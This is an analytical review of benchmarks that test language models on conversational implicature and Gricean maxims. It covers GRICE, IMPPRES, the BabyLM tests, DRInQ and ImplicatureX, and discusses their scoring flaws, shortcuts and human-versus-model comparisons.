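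People may find it hard to identify which maxim a remark violates. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked participants which of Grice's assumptions various remarks violated. For every type of remark, the most common answer was "none", and the pattern of answers didn't clearly differ between types. GPT-3.5 almost always reported a violation, even for remarks meant to contain none. These results make the maxim labels less certain, but they don't make the questions unfair, because a person can understand a remark without being able to name the maxim behind it.

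Some replies fit both quantity and relation, like Bjorkman's syllabus example. *Manner implicatures and how to spot them* (Rett, 2020) discusses a person who, when asked about a presentation, replies that the handout was well-formatted. Rett explains the implied criticism through quantity, but a test writer could just as easily classify the reply under relation, with the example about Charlie's uncle.

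Some researchers merge or add categories. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), a study of courtroom testimony, groups quantity with quality, on the grounds that nobody can judge whether a witness has said enough without knowing what the witness knows. Schwellenbach (2025), in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, keeps four principles like Grice's and adds a fifth for social conformity. Emily's gentle refusal might fit this fifth principle better than manner, since Park and colleagues explain her vagueness as a way to preserve social harmony.

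There is some evidence that the categories reflect real differences. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) tested small models trained on limited amounts of text. Scores on some of the categories were closely related when the models had been trained on little text, and less so when they had been trained on more. This would be surprising if the labels were arbitrary, but differences in how the researchers wrote each category's questions could have the same effect.

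## Controlled questions about single maxims: generated dialogues, scalar words and paired replies

MultiPragEval's questions differ in topic, wording and the quality of their options as well as in maxim, so it is hard to tell why one category is harder than another. Other researchers use simpler questions that are easier to control. They generate dialogues by rule, swap a single word such as "some" for "all", or compare two replies to the same question.

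### Dialogues generated from a grammar

Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *GRICE*, wrote a program that generates conversations about people, fruit and rooms. It first creates a small world and records how many apples are in which room, who put them there and where each person has been. A grammar then builds each exchange by picking a topic, such as where an object is, then a type of question and answer, then a sentence pattern, and finally filling in the names. The program also swaps in synonyms, replaces nouns with pronouns and shortens questions to "What about the apples?" Because the facts are recorded, it can write out what each reply means without human labelling.

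The replies carry five kinds of meaning.

| Kind | Question | Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Where did you see the apples? | There is a basket in the kitchen | The apples are in the kitchen |
| Strengthening | Are some of the apples in the kitchen? | All of them are there | Not just some, but all of them are |
| Limiting | Are all the apples in the kitchen? | Some are | Not all of them are |
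| Ignorance | Where did you see Jack? | He was in the kitchen or the bedroom | The speaker isn't sure where Jack was |
| Close-but | Did you put the apples in the kitchen? | I was in the living room | No |

"Strengthening" isn't really an implicature, since the speaker says outright that all the apples are there. It makes up more than a fifth of the training exchanges.

In the main task, a model chooses among four interpretations of a reply. In one item, Alice asks about the apples, and Bob replies that Jack "put them in the kitchen and went to the bedroom." The correct option says that Jack put the apples in the kitchen and then went to the bedroom, which makes explicit the order Bob implied. The wrong options reverse the order, replace the apples with oranges, or put the apples in the bedroom. The correct option repeats Bob's words in nearly the same order, so a model could find it by matching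 words.

In a second task, the model answers follow-up questions in one word, such as whether Bob knows where the oranges are. The correct answer is "no", because Bob said earlier that they might be in the kitchen or on the patio, which implies that he doesn't know.

Zheng and colleagues trained several small neural networks on 6,000 of these dialogues, each with ten exchanges. On the main task, the best network scored 97.3%, close to the human score of 98.5%. On the follow-up questions, the same type of network scored 67.3% and people scored 97.5%.

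The researchers suspected that the networks had memorised patterns of words. In the example above, "I was in the living room" means "no" because of how the program pairs that kind of reply with that kind of question. From 60,000 exchanges, a network can learn this pairing as a fixed rule without inferring why Bob mentions the living room. The test dialogues come from the same grammar, so the rule works there too.

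The lower score on follow-up questions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because those questions are also harder in other ways. The network has to pick one word from its whole vocabulary instead of one option out of four. Adding a component that had learned to write out the meaning of each reply raised the score to 73.1%, so the original network had evidently missed some implied meanings that would have helped it.

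### Training on implicature and testing elsewhere

Testing a model on questions from a different source is a better check on what it has learned. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained three small language models on indirect answers like those in Circa and LUDWIG. They trained some versions only on whether each reply meant "yes" or "no", and others also on explanations of the correct answer written by GPT-4o-mini.

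Adding explanations to the training data helped. The best model, Gemma-2-2B, scored 82.2% on new examples of the same kind after training on answers alone and 93.3% after training on explanations too. The higher score matched that of Llama 3.1 70B, which is about 35 times larger and had no such training. These figures are F1 scores, which combine how often a model's "yes" or "no" is right with how many of the true cases it finds.

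Gemma also improved on other tests, though by very different amounts.

| Test | Before training | After training with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| LUDWIG | 61.4% | 76.4% |
| IMPPRES (described below) | 39.2% | 46.7% |
| Figurative sentences (FigQA) | 62.1% | 63.7% |
| What a speaker takes for granted | 17.4% | 44.3% |
| What an expression refers to | 15.8% | 69.3% |

LUDWIG isn't a clean test of transfer, because some of the training examples paired its questions with new replies. The largest gains may also have less to do with pragmatics than they seem to. After training on answers alone, Gemma scored only 4.3% on the reference questions, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form. The explanations may have helped it use that form.

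*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind MultiPragEval) later adapted this method to a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and found little transfer. The model gained 2.5 points on LUDWIG but lost about 3.5 on PragMega.

Their own method, PragReST, has a model write 6,000 practice questions and discard the half it rates lowest. The model then answers the rest, with instructions to compare what the speaker said with what they could have said. For Barb, the reasoning would be that if she had meant to come to the party, she would probably have said so. The model is then trained on its own successful answers with the instructions removed, so it learns to reason this way unprompted. In the final stage of training, a copy of the original model grades the trained model's answers.

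The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-14B. The metonymy questions ask what an expression stands for, such as "blue jacket" for a sailor.

| Version | PragMega | LUDWIG | Metonymy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| Practice with general reasoning about context | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| Practice comparing alternatives | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% |
| People | 86.4% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

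This is better evidence of transfer, since none of the practice questions came from the benchmarks. The improvement over the original model also appeared in repeated runs and in models from two other companies. The extra benefit of comparing alternatives is less certain. The PragMega percentages are consistent with a test of 169 questions, which would mean the two kinds of practice differed by only two answers. On LUDWIG, three further runs with alternatives averaged 85.1%, less than a percentage point above the single run with general reasoning.

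PragReST reduced the Qwen models' literal-reading errors on PragMega from 30 to 15, but it did not reduce errors in which a model read too much into the story. It also barely improved results on courtroom testimony, where a witness may answer clearly and still damage their own side. The correlation between Qwen3-14B's judgements of such damage and people's was 0.05 before training and 0.06 after.

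### Two acceptable answers for "some"

Template sentences are safer for testing than for training. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) built the IMPPRES test from templates but advised against training on it because a model could learn to exploit the regularities in the sentences.

In IMPPRES, a model sees two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Each pair has two labels, one for a strictly literal reader and one for a reader who draws the implicature.

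| First sentence | Second sentence | Literal reader | Reader who draws the implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo ate some of the cake | Jo didn't eat all of the cake | Neutral | Follows |
| Jo ate some of the cake | Jo ate all of the cake | Neutral | Contradicts |
| Jo ate all of the cake | Jo ate some of the cake | Follows | Contradicts |

The words in control pairs, such as "all" and "none", contradict each other on either reading. If a model gets these pairs wrong, its other answers are weak evidence about implicature, because it can't reliably handle what the words mean.

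Only BERT, a 2018 language model that the researchers had trained on ordinary sentence pairs, passed all the controls. On "some" and "all", 55% of its answers matched the implicature, 36% matched the literal reading and 9% matched neither. It had probably learned the inference from general text, since the sentence pairs contained few examples. When three experts checked 200 of the pairs, at least two of them agreed on an implicature in only three pairs.

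BERT did worse with other words. It treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and "or" and "and" as well. The failure was in vocabulary, which reasoning about the speaker depends on. A reader who doesn't know that "excellent" is stronger than "good" can't work out why a speaker chose the weaker word.

### Why some words imply more than others

People also draw the inference more readily from some words than from others. "Some" reliably conveys "not all", but "The soup is warm" only rarely conveys that the soup is not hot. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity, and because of it a model shouldn't always draw the inference. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) uses 152 adjective items, each answered by about 40 people. In two of its three sources, the human answer was "yes" for only 32 of 120 items.

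*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests scalar diversity with 60 pairs of words, each in 100 sentences. One sentence is "The movie is good", and a model gets it right by preferring "The movie is not excellent" to "The movie is excellent". The study measures this preference in three ways:

1. Compare the probabilities of the two sentences as continuations of "The movie is good".
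2. Ask about each sentence separately, "Can you conclude this?", and compare the probabilities of "Yes".
3. Show both sentences with numbers and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2".

Comparing probabilities directly mostly gave the lowest accuracy. The gap was largest for the Qwen2 models, which scored very low with this method but often close to 100% when the prompt included both sentences. The direct and prompted results were only weakly correlated.

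The difference may arise partly because the direct method measures what text is likely to come next, and people seldom spell out their implicatures. Someone who calls a film good may be more likely to praise it further than to deny that it is excellent. The word "not" also makes one sentence longer, which tends to lower its probability. A low score may therefore reflect how people write rather than a failure to understand "good".

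The prompted scores have a different problem, which is that a model can reject "The movie is excellent" just because "good" doesn't entail "excellent", without inferring anything about the speaker. The strictly literal answer is that the film may or may not be excellent, but the prompts don't offer it. IMPPRES includes that option as its neutral label.

Accuracy alone also can't show whether a model follows scalar diversity, because this scoring counts the implicature as correct for every word pair. The study therefore arranges the pairs by how readily they trigger the inference and measures how steeply accuracy falls along that order. A slope of 0 means the model treats all the pairs alike. The two prompted columns below use the simplest wording.

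| Model | Direct probability | One sentence at a time | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.28 | −1.15 |
| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −2.37 | −2.24 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | −0.28 | −2.06 | 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.29 | −2.25 | −0.003 |

The same Qwen2 model can appear to follow scalar diversity closely or to ignore it, depending on the method. The slopes of 0 may come from the format. In all the prompts that the study prints, the implicature is option 1, so a model that always preferred "1" would score 100% with a slope of 0. Wording also mattered, as Qwen2 7B's slope with both sentences changed from almost 0 to −1.91 when its prompt began "You are a helpful writing assistant". Swapping the options would test for a preference for "1", and deleting "The movie is good" would show whether the models choose "not excellent" even without that statement.

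A model can also draw more implicatures while becoming less like a human reader. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, altered the lists of numbers that four models use to represent sentences. The change moved each "some" sentence towards the corresponding "not all" sentence, and did the same for 120 other word pairs. When Cho applied the change equally strongly to every pair, implicature readings became much more common, but the order of the pairs bore almost no relation to the original one (correlations between −0.02 and 0.05). Varying the strength from pair to pair preserved more of the order (correlations of 0.27 to 0.39), though Cho's choice of strengths may have produced part of this result.

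### Choosing between a cooperative reply and an odd one

A test of the maxims can also avoid requiring the model to interpret what a speaker means. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* adapts a test that Luca Surian and colleagues gave to children in 1996. One puppet asked a question, two others answered, and the child had to pick the silly answer. To "How do you prefer your tea?", one puppet replied "With milk" and the other "In a cup", which is true but useless.

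The BabyLMs in the title are models trained on fewer than 10 million or 100 million tokens, to bring their training closer to a child's experience of language. The researchers didn't ask them which answer was silly. A model passed an item if it gave the cooperative reply a higher probability, averaged over the tokens so that length mattered less:

average log p(cooperative reply | question) > average log p(odd reply | question)

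Guessing would score 50%. The table gives averages for four models of each BabyLM size, alongside OLMo-1B, a model trained on 3 trillion tokens.

| Category | Odd reply | Under 10 million | Under 100 million | OLMo-1B | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say enough | "In a cup" (how do you prefer your tea?) | 48% | 58% | 76% | 58% |
| Don't say too much | "My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes." | 47% | 59% | 83% | 78% |
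| Be truthful | "I live on the moon" | 69% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Be relevant | "I know your name" (what games do you know?) | 61% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Be polite | "I hate it" (do you like my dress?) | 63% | 64% | 67% | 93% |

More training text helped most with the two kinds of quantity. The children's scores are only a rough comparison, because they come from eight children who each heard five conversations per category. Their 58% for "say enough" is about 23 correct answers out of 40.

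GPT-4 expanded the original 25 conversations to 125, and the researchers turned these into 2,250 items by rewording the questions and changing the speakers' names. Each category therefore has only 25 different pairs of replies, and a model that consistently got one pair wrong would lose 4 points.

"In a cup" may also be a more familiar phrase than "With milk", so a model could prefer it regardless of the question. One of the smallest models scored 33% on "say enough", well below chance, so it usually preferred the uninformative reply. Differences in familiarity can also make a category too easy. A model can give "I live on the moon" a low probability because people rarely write it, without representing truthfulness.

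### Spotting a breach and understanding it

PILAPS also uses the sentence "I live on the moon", which Bianka says to her date. A model passes the BabyLM item by assigning a higher probability to "I live in London". To pass the PILAPS item, it has to accept that Bianka gave the strange reply and infer that she doesn't want her date to know her address. A model could do the first perfectly and still take Bianka's reply literally.

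Understanding an implicature also doesn't always require detecting a breach. Barb's "I have to work" carries an implicature, but it wouldn't stand out in a test for odd answers. The BabyLM scores therefore measure sensitivity to what people usually say in conversation, which may help a listener notice flouting but isn't enough to work out what the speaker means.

The BabyLM test leaves out manner, which would be especially hard to test by comparing probabilities. A breach of manner often involves long or unusual wording, and a model tends to assign such wording a low probability whether or not it connects the wording with an implied meaning. For example, it could assign "She got the machine to stop" a lower probability than "She stopped the machine" without inferring anything about how she stopped it.

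Cong (2024), in *Manner implicatures in large language models*, used three measures to study whether models distinguish such shades of meaning. The first, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a text, so it is higher for less likely wording. The second compares the lists of numbers a model uses to represent different expressions, to see how similarly it treats their meanings. The third is prompting, in which the model is asked a question in words. Surprisal alone can show that a model finds a phrase unusual, while prompting can be used to ask what the phrase implies. But *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* points out that Cong did not directly compare probabilities and prompts within the same models, so a difference between the two could come from the models as well as from the method.

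## One question in several contexts: DRInQ

In the PragMega item about Nate, his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going ..." If she had looked at a clock showing midnight instead, the same words would probably have meant "Why are you leaving so late?" Arai and Ren (2026) built the *DRInQ* benchmark on such changes in context. In each item, an everyday question appears in a context, and the task is to identify what the speaker is implying. The question's wording stays the same across contexts, so only the context can change the right answer.

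In one item, a timid house guest asks the host, who is sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" For each option, the right-hand column below gives an invented situation in which it would fit.

| Option | Where it would be right |
|---|---|
| Please close the window | The guest and the drafty window (the correct answer here) |
| You should put on a jacket | A parent watches a child leave the house in winter |
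| I'm offering to turn on the heater | A host notices a guest shivering |
| That was a cruel thing to do | Someone has just seen a friend snub a beggar |
| I would like to know whether you feel cold | A nurse is checking on a patient |

This design removes some of the surface cues in earlier tests. A model that took every remark about the cold as a familiar hint, like PragMega's "I am getting cold", would choose the answer about the window even when the speaker was offering to turn on the heater. The wrong options are also probably as well written as the right one, since each was written as the right answer for another context. In SwordsmanImp, by contrast, the wrong options were noticeably shorter than the right one.

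Arai and Ren argue that lexical cues alone can't be enough to succeed at the task, but a model could still solve their own example by matching words, because "Please close the window" is the only option that repeats a noun from the context.

An earlier Korean test also kept the wording fixed and gave each remark two contexts. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 such pairs for *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*. In one context, "It's nice outside" answers a question about the weather. In the other, a wife says it to her husband, who has spent the day on the sofa, to suggest that they go out. The direct reading is right half the time, so a model can't do well by always rejecting it. Most of the 12 models did much better on the direct items. GPT-4, for example, scored 85% on those and 58% on the indirect ones. Claude 3 Opus scored 69% on direct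 items and 75% on indirect ones, and people scored 75% and 80%. DRInQ extends the idea from two readings of a remark to several.

### How GPT-4o and human raters made the items

Arai and Ren picked 30 everyday questions by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-4o expand them to 300. They removed unnatural questions and duplicates. For each remaining question, they recorded a default reading, meaning how it would be understood without any context. The default reading of "Have you done your homework?" is that the speaker wants to know whether you have.

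To find other things a speaker might do with the same question, they turned to speech-act theory, which J. L. Austin and John Searle developed to classify utterances by what people do in making them, such as requesting, promising or apologising. Arai and Ren used 23 of these acts as intent labels. For each question, they ranked the labels by how far their meaning was from the default reading and favoured the most distant ones.

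Given a question and an intent, GPT-4o wrote three contexts, each with an implied comment. For the homework question, it wrote a scolding in which a father sternly asks his daughter while she is playing a game, and an assertion in which a panicked student asks some classmates, implying "I haven't finished my homework!" GPT-4o could also decline, as it did when the intent was to promise. Arai and Ren discarded any implied comment that was too close to the default reading. Each question had at least five intents and three contexts per intent, for a total of at least 4,500 contexts.

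The five options for each item are the comment written for its context, the default reading, and three comments written for other intents. Arai and Ren recruited 62 raters online and kept an item only if at least four of five raters chose the same option, which left 819 items. The raters' choice counted as correct even when GPT-4o had generated the item to have a different answer.

That rule makes the answers more reliable but weakens the balance of the design. With 819 items for 300 questions, each question has fewer than three items on average. Many options must therefore appear only as wrong answers, and the right answers could still differ from them systematically.

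### Scores on the hard items

For their main comparison, Arai and Ren selected 400 harder items. Guessing would score 20%, and each model saw three solved examples first.

| Who or what answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini, Qwen2.5 72B | 56% |
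| GPT-5 nano | 45% |
| People | 88% |

Asking the models to explain their choices made little difference, except that GPT-5 mini gained 6 points. Arai and Ren suggest that reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was two points ahead of DeepSeek-V3 with the plain prompt and one point behind when both were asked to explain their choices.

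Arai and Ren chose the 400 items partly because models and raters agreed on them less often, or because the raters had rejected the interpretation GPT-4o intended, so these scores are not a general error rate. The raters' answer matched GPT-4o's intended one on only 27% of the hard items, compared with 94% of the remaining items.

The human score also has a built-in advantage, because it appears to come from the same raters whose agreement determined the right answers. If so, it could hardly have been below 80%, since an item was included only if at least four of the five raters chose the same option. A new group of people might do worse.

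The 27% also complicates one of the paper's main conclusions, that models can write plausible scenarios but often fail to recover the intended meaning when interpreting them. GPT-4o chose the raters' answer on 62% of the hard items, although its own intended answer matched theirs on only 27%. So on at least 35% of the hard items, it chose the raters' answer over the one it had intended when writing the item. Many of these items seem to be hard because GPT-4o wrote a context that didn't support its intended meaning.

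In the introduction to their paper, Arai and Ren call GPT-4o the best model and report that it scored 76% on the hard items, but their results table gives it 62%, behind o3 and both Claude models. The 62% is the better figure to cite because it is an average of three runs and is reported with its margin of variation. Arai and Ren don't explain the 76%, which may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment.

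A third figure, 82%, is GPT-4o's score on the full set of items in a later experiment on prompts. It doesn't fit the 62% very well. If both came from the same set-up, GPT-4o would have had to answer practically all of the 419 easier items correctly:

(0.82 × 819 − 0.62 × 400) / 419 ≈ 1.01

The result is slightly above 100%. Rounding and variation between runs could explain this, but a difference in the prompts or items seems more likely.

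### Reading too much into a remark

In PILAPS, the weaker models often took a remark at face value when it implied something more. Arai and Ren describe the opposite mistake, over-reading, in which a model takes the speaker to imply more than the context supports.

In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a friendly offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren call this malintent attribution and suggest the model interpreted the speaker's confidence as condescension. People were more charitable when the context did not clearly indicate hostility.

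Their other typical error is to focus too much on one detail. In one example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music now asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People thought the parent wanted the volume lowered, but a model interpreted the question as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. That is possible, but it assumes that the parent regrets ignoring the request, and the sheepish look could just as well come from the awkwardness of asking.

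Similar errors appear in other tests. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which covers literary and linguistic analysis, includes a conversation in which someone announces a lot of backstory and the other person replies, "Drop the lore man." In current slang, this could be an eager request to hear it. DeepSeek-R1 interpreted the reply as meaning that the listener was impatient and didn't want the backstory.

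Models that process speech can rely too heavily on a detail of the voice. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested two of them on English and Mandarin recordings. Access to the speaker's voice made the models report sarcasm more often when there was none, but didn't help them detect more real cases. Changing only the pitch and pauses made them wrongly report sarcasm in up to 60% of utterances, even though the speakers in the recordings didn't signal sarcasm that way.

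The same model can make both kinds of mistake. *(RSA)²* (2025) expands PragMega's ironic stories to 50 and adds a version of each in which the speaker is sincere. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, had to choose what the speaker meant, it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.95 for sincere remarks but only 0.48 for ironic ones, which suggests a strong bias toward literal readings. When it had to say whether a remark was literal or ironic, it gave the correct label a probability of 0.88 for ironic remarks but only 0.55 for sincere ones. Mentioning irony in the question may have made the model more likely to label remarks ironic.

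It is harder to say whether over-reading is common, because Arai and Ren print one example of each error without reporting how many there were. Their selection of hard items also favours over-reading. GPT-4o's contexts were meant to move each question away from its plain meaning, and on most of the hard items people rejected GPT-4o's interpretation. Where they preferred a plainer one, a model that accepted GPT-4o's was over-reading by definition. DRInQ is good evidence that models over-read, but it can't show that they do so more often than they miss an implicature.

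The two mistakes would also affect users differently. Kou and colleagues warn that an overly literal assistant may give answers that are technically correct but miss what the user meant. An assistant that reads too much into a question may respond to a complaint or an insult that the user never intended.

### Prompts that discourage over-reading

Arai and Ren tried to correct these errors with four prompts, which they tested on six GPT models. In one, they told the model to be generous about the speaker's intentions. In another, they told it not to infer anything from a detail unless the detail was clearly relevant to asking the question. In a third, they told it to first work out what the question means on its own, then consider whether the context changes that, and then choose. The fourth combined all three.

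The small models gained most. On the full set, GPT-5 nano rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 mini from 71% to 81%, while the larger models' scores hardly changed. The step-by-step procedure helped more than either warning. Sato and colleagues also improved scores by adding instructions, but theirs encouraged models to look beyond the literal meaning, while the instructions here mostly discourage them from doing so.

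GPT-5 nano's gain is probably not all due to better interpretation. Its starting score of 41% on the full set is below the 45% it got on the hard items alone, which would mean it did worse on the easier ones. Something else must have lowered the 41%, perhaps trouble with the prompt or the required answer format. GPT-5 mini's 10-point gain is a more reliable indication of how much the prompts can help.

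### Shortcuts that remain

The default reading is always among the options, and it is often easy to recognise because it repeats the question, as in "I would like to know whether you feel cold." A model could rule it out if it were never correct, as with PragMega's literal option, or do well by ignoring the context if it were often correct.

Arai and Ren don't report how often the default is correct, but their figures set an upper limit. GPT-4o's intended answer is never meant to be the default, so the default can be right only where the raters rejected that answer. They did so on 33% of all items and 73% of the hard ones. The figures for the hard and easier items combine to about 39%, not 33%, so the overall limit is approximate. The true shares are probably well below these limits, since the raters could also choose one of the three comments written for other intents.

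But the share isn't zero. In the volume item, "Please lower the volume" is almost certainly what the question means without any context. A program that always chose the default reading could in theory beat o3 on the hard items, and the published results don't rule this out. It would be easy to check, since the dataset is public. The answer would also help explain the prompting gains, because the most successful prompt has the model start with what the question means on its own.

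Contexts that name the speaker's tone give models another shortcut. The instructions to GPT-4o listed tone and expression as things a context could include, and asked for a context that would make the intent "true and obvious". A model can match "sternly" with a scolding, or "panicked" with a confession about unfinished homework, without working out why anyone would ask the question. The raters agreed with GPT-4o's interpretation most often, close to 90% of the time, when the question was an insult or a rhetorical comment, and the tone of such questions is usually plain.

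A context that leaves out the speaker's tone can make an insult hard to recognize. Arai and Ren asked people to write contexts in which "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" is an insult. One person wrote that a husband asks his wife this the day after a home-cooked meal went wrong. Because the context doesn't describe his tone, he could equally be consoling her. In GPT-4o's version, an adult child asks the question "mockingly" after seeing a parent's messy dining area, which makes the insult much clearer.

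Tone is legitimate evidence, but a listener has to judge from a voice or a face whether someone is mocking, whereas these items describe the tone in words. Relying on those words can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In both of the printed errors, the model seems to have given too much weight to one of them, "confidently" for the sibling and "sheepish" for the parent. Deleting those two words or replacing them with neutral ones would show how much they influenced the answers.

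## Removing the utterance or cancelling the implicature: ImplicatureX

DRInQ keeps a question fixed and changes the situation around it. Another way to test a model's understanding is to have the speaker cancel the implicature, as Barb does when she adds that she might be able to leave early. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicatureX, a test built from 271 implicatures, each with a cancelling remark.

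In the opening example, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with. Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Her words are only about Cai, but she implies that Bo could help by buying the drinks. Then she adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now." What she said about Cai may still be true, but Bo now has less reason to go to the shop and should ask Cai first.

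### Where the items came from

| Type | Items | Source | What the speaker or writer says | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" | 46 | Recorded telephone calls | Some places "nail them for tax" | Not all places do |
| News text | 31 | *The Wall Street Journal* | Growers have Fuji apple strains that age as well as Granny apples | Fuji apples last as long as Granny apples |
| Synthetic exchanges | 144 | Earlier tests, including PragMega, Circa and George and Mamidi's dialogues | Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks | Bo can help by buying them |
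| Natural exchanges | 50 | Recorded telephone calls | "We're close to the golf course" | The speakers play golf near their home |

Two professional linguists judged whether each implicature in a first batch was plausible and whether the remark meant to cancel it did so. They agreed about 85% of the time on both questions. One of them then checked the other five batches alone. As a result, the researchers replaced 18 implicatures and 27 cancelling remarks and dropped seven items.

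Some of the natural items are still doubtful. In the golf example, the cancelling remark is that the house is taking up time. That is a reason to play less golf, but the speakers could still play near home when they do.

### Recognition, cancellation and belief update

The prompt contains the context, the speaker's words and the implied belief, and the model labels this interpretation true or false. The researchers use the probability of "True" as the model's probability for the belief, averaged over both orders of the two options. For OpenAI's models, they ask the question ten times and count the answers, so the probability can only change in steps of 0.1.

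They then score three things:

1. Recognition: the belief is more probable than its negation once the speaker has spoken.

   P(belief | context, utterance) > P(not belief | context, utterance)

2. Cancellation: the belief becomes less probable after the cancelling remark.

   P(belief | context, utterance, cancelling remark) < P(belief | context, utterance)

3. Belief update: the model passes both on the same item.

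Some invented probabilities for the belief that Bo can help by buying drinks show how the scoring works.

| Before the remark | After the remark | Recognition | Cancellation | Belief update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The model in the second row gets full marks although it still thinks Bo should probably buy the drinks.

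### A lean towards "false"

People recognised 91% of the implicatures in the synthetic exchanges and 78% in the natural ones. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues mainly discuss the largest and newest models of each family. Of these, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, did best on the synthetic exchanges, with 81%, and Llama 3.3 70B did best on the natural ones, with 60%. Models did about as well as people on "some" and on the news text.

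Every other model in the main comparison scored below 50% on the natural exchanges, which Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues describe as worse than random. But the implied belief is the right answer to every recognition item, so a program would score 100% by always answering "true" and 0% by always answering "false". GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 44%, therefore rejected the belief more often than it accepted it, while random guessing would have scored about 50%. The smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored exactly 0% on all four types. Reversing the order of the options can't correct for a bias toward "true" or "false", because it only removes a preference for an option's position.

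A tendency to answer "true" can look like skill in the same way. Qwen 3 4B scored 78% on the natural exchanges, the same as people, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 48%. Gemma 3 4B also beat the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, by 70% to 46%. This is more likely because the small models accept beliefs readily than because they understand telephone calls better.

The wording of the question may lead a careful model to answer "false" even if it recognises what the speaker was hinting at. Kou and colleagues note that a model can treat a true-or-false question as a logic problem, in which case the literal answer is correct. Living close to a golf course doesn't entail playing on it.

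Kou and colleagues also show how to check for such a bias. In their own test of "some" and "or", they reworded the question so that a model that drew the implicature would answer "No" instead of "Yes". With the original question, reasoning seemed to make one model, Magistral-Small, draw more implicatures. With the reworded question, reasoning lowered its rate of drawing them by 53 points, so it had mostly made the model more likely to answer "Yes". ImplicatureX has no such reversed question.

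The human scores avoid the problem because the researchers calculated them differently. Ninety people rated how likely each belief was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers compared each rating with that person's average, and counted an item as recognised if the ratings were above average overall. Someone who gave low ratings to everything would not be penalised, whereas a model biased towards "false" loses marks on every item where that bias decides the answer. Part of the gap in recognition between people and models could therefore come from the scoring. Measuring each model's probabilities against its own average would make the comparison fairer.

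### The belief without the conversation

In a partial-input test, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed both the context and the utterance. The model saw only the belief and a question about whether it already thought the belief was true. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and seven smaller models still gave the expected answer to every "some" item. The table compares scores with and without the conversation.

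| Model | "Some": with | "Some": without | Synthetic: with | Synthetic: without | Natural: with | Natural: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 100% | 77% | 88% | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 69% | 83% | 44% | 46% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 94% | 96% | 77% | 76% | 42% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 83% | 96% | 81% | 44% | 44% | 20% |

On LUDWIG, GPT-4 got about half of its margin over guessing from the reply alone. Here the models saw no reply at all. A score of 100% on the "some" items doesn't show that a model inferred anything from the speaker's choice of words, since it could have got the same score without seeing them.

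Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues raise the possibility that models have memorised the step from "some" to "not all". A simpler explanation is that a model could accept the belief from general knowledge. The belief in their printed prompt reads "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", and very little is true of all places. The belief also contains the word "some", so deleting the utterance doesn't remove the word that carries the implicature.

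GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 36 points higher on the synthetic exchanges when it could read them, reaching 81%. The increase is better evidence of inference than the final score. Llama 3.3 70B scored 11 points lower. This doesn't prove that Llama ignored the conversation, because the researchers had to reword the question when they removed the conversation, and the new wording may have made Llama more likely to answer "true".

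Some use of prior belief is also legitimate. In Grice's account, hearers rely on background knowledge, and an interpretation that was already plausible is more likely to be what the speaker meant. No one asked people to rate the beliefs without the conversations, so we don't know how many they would have accepted.

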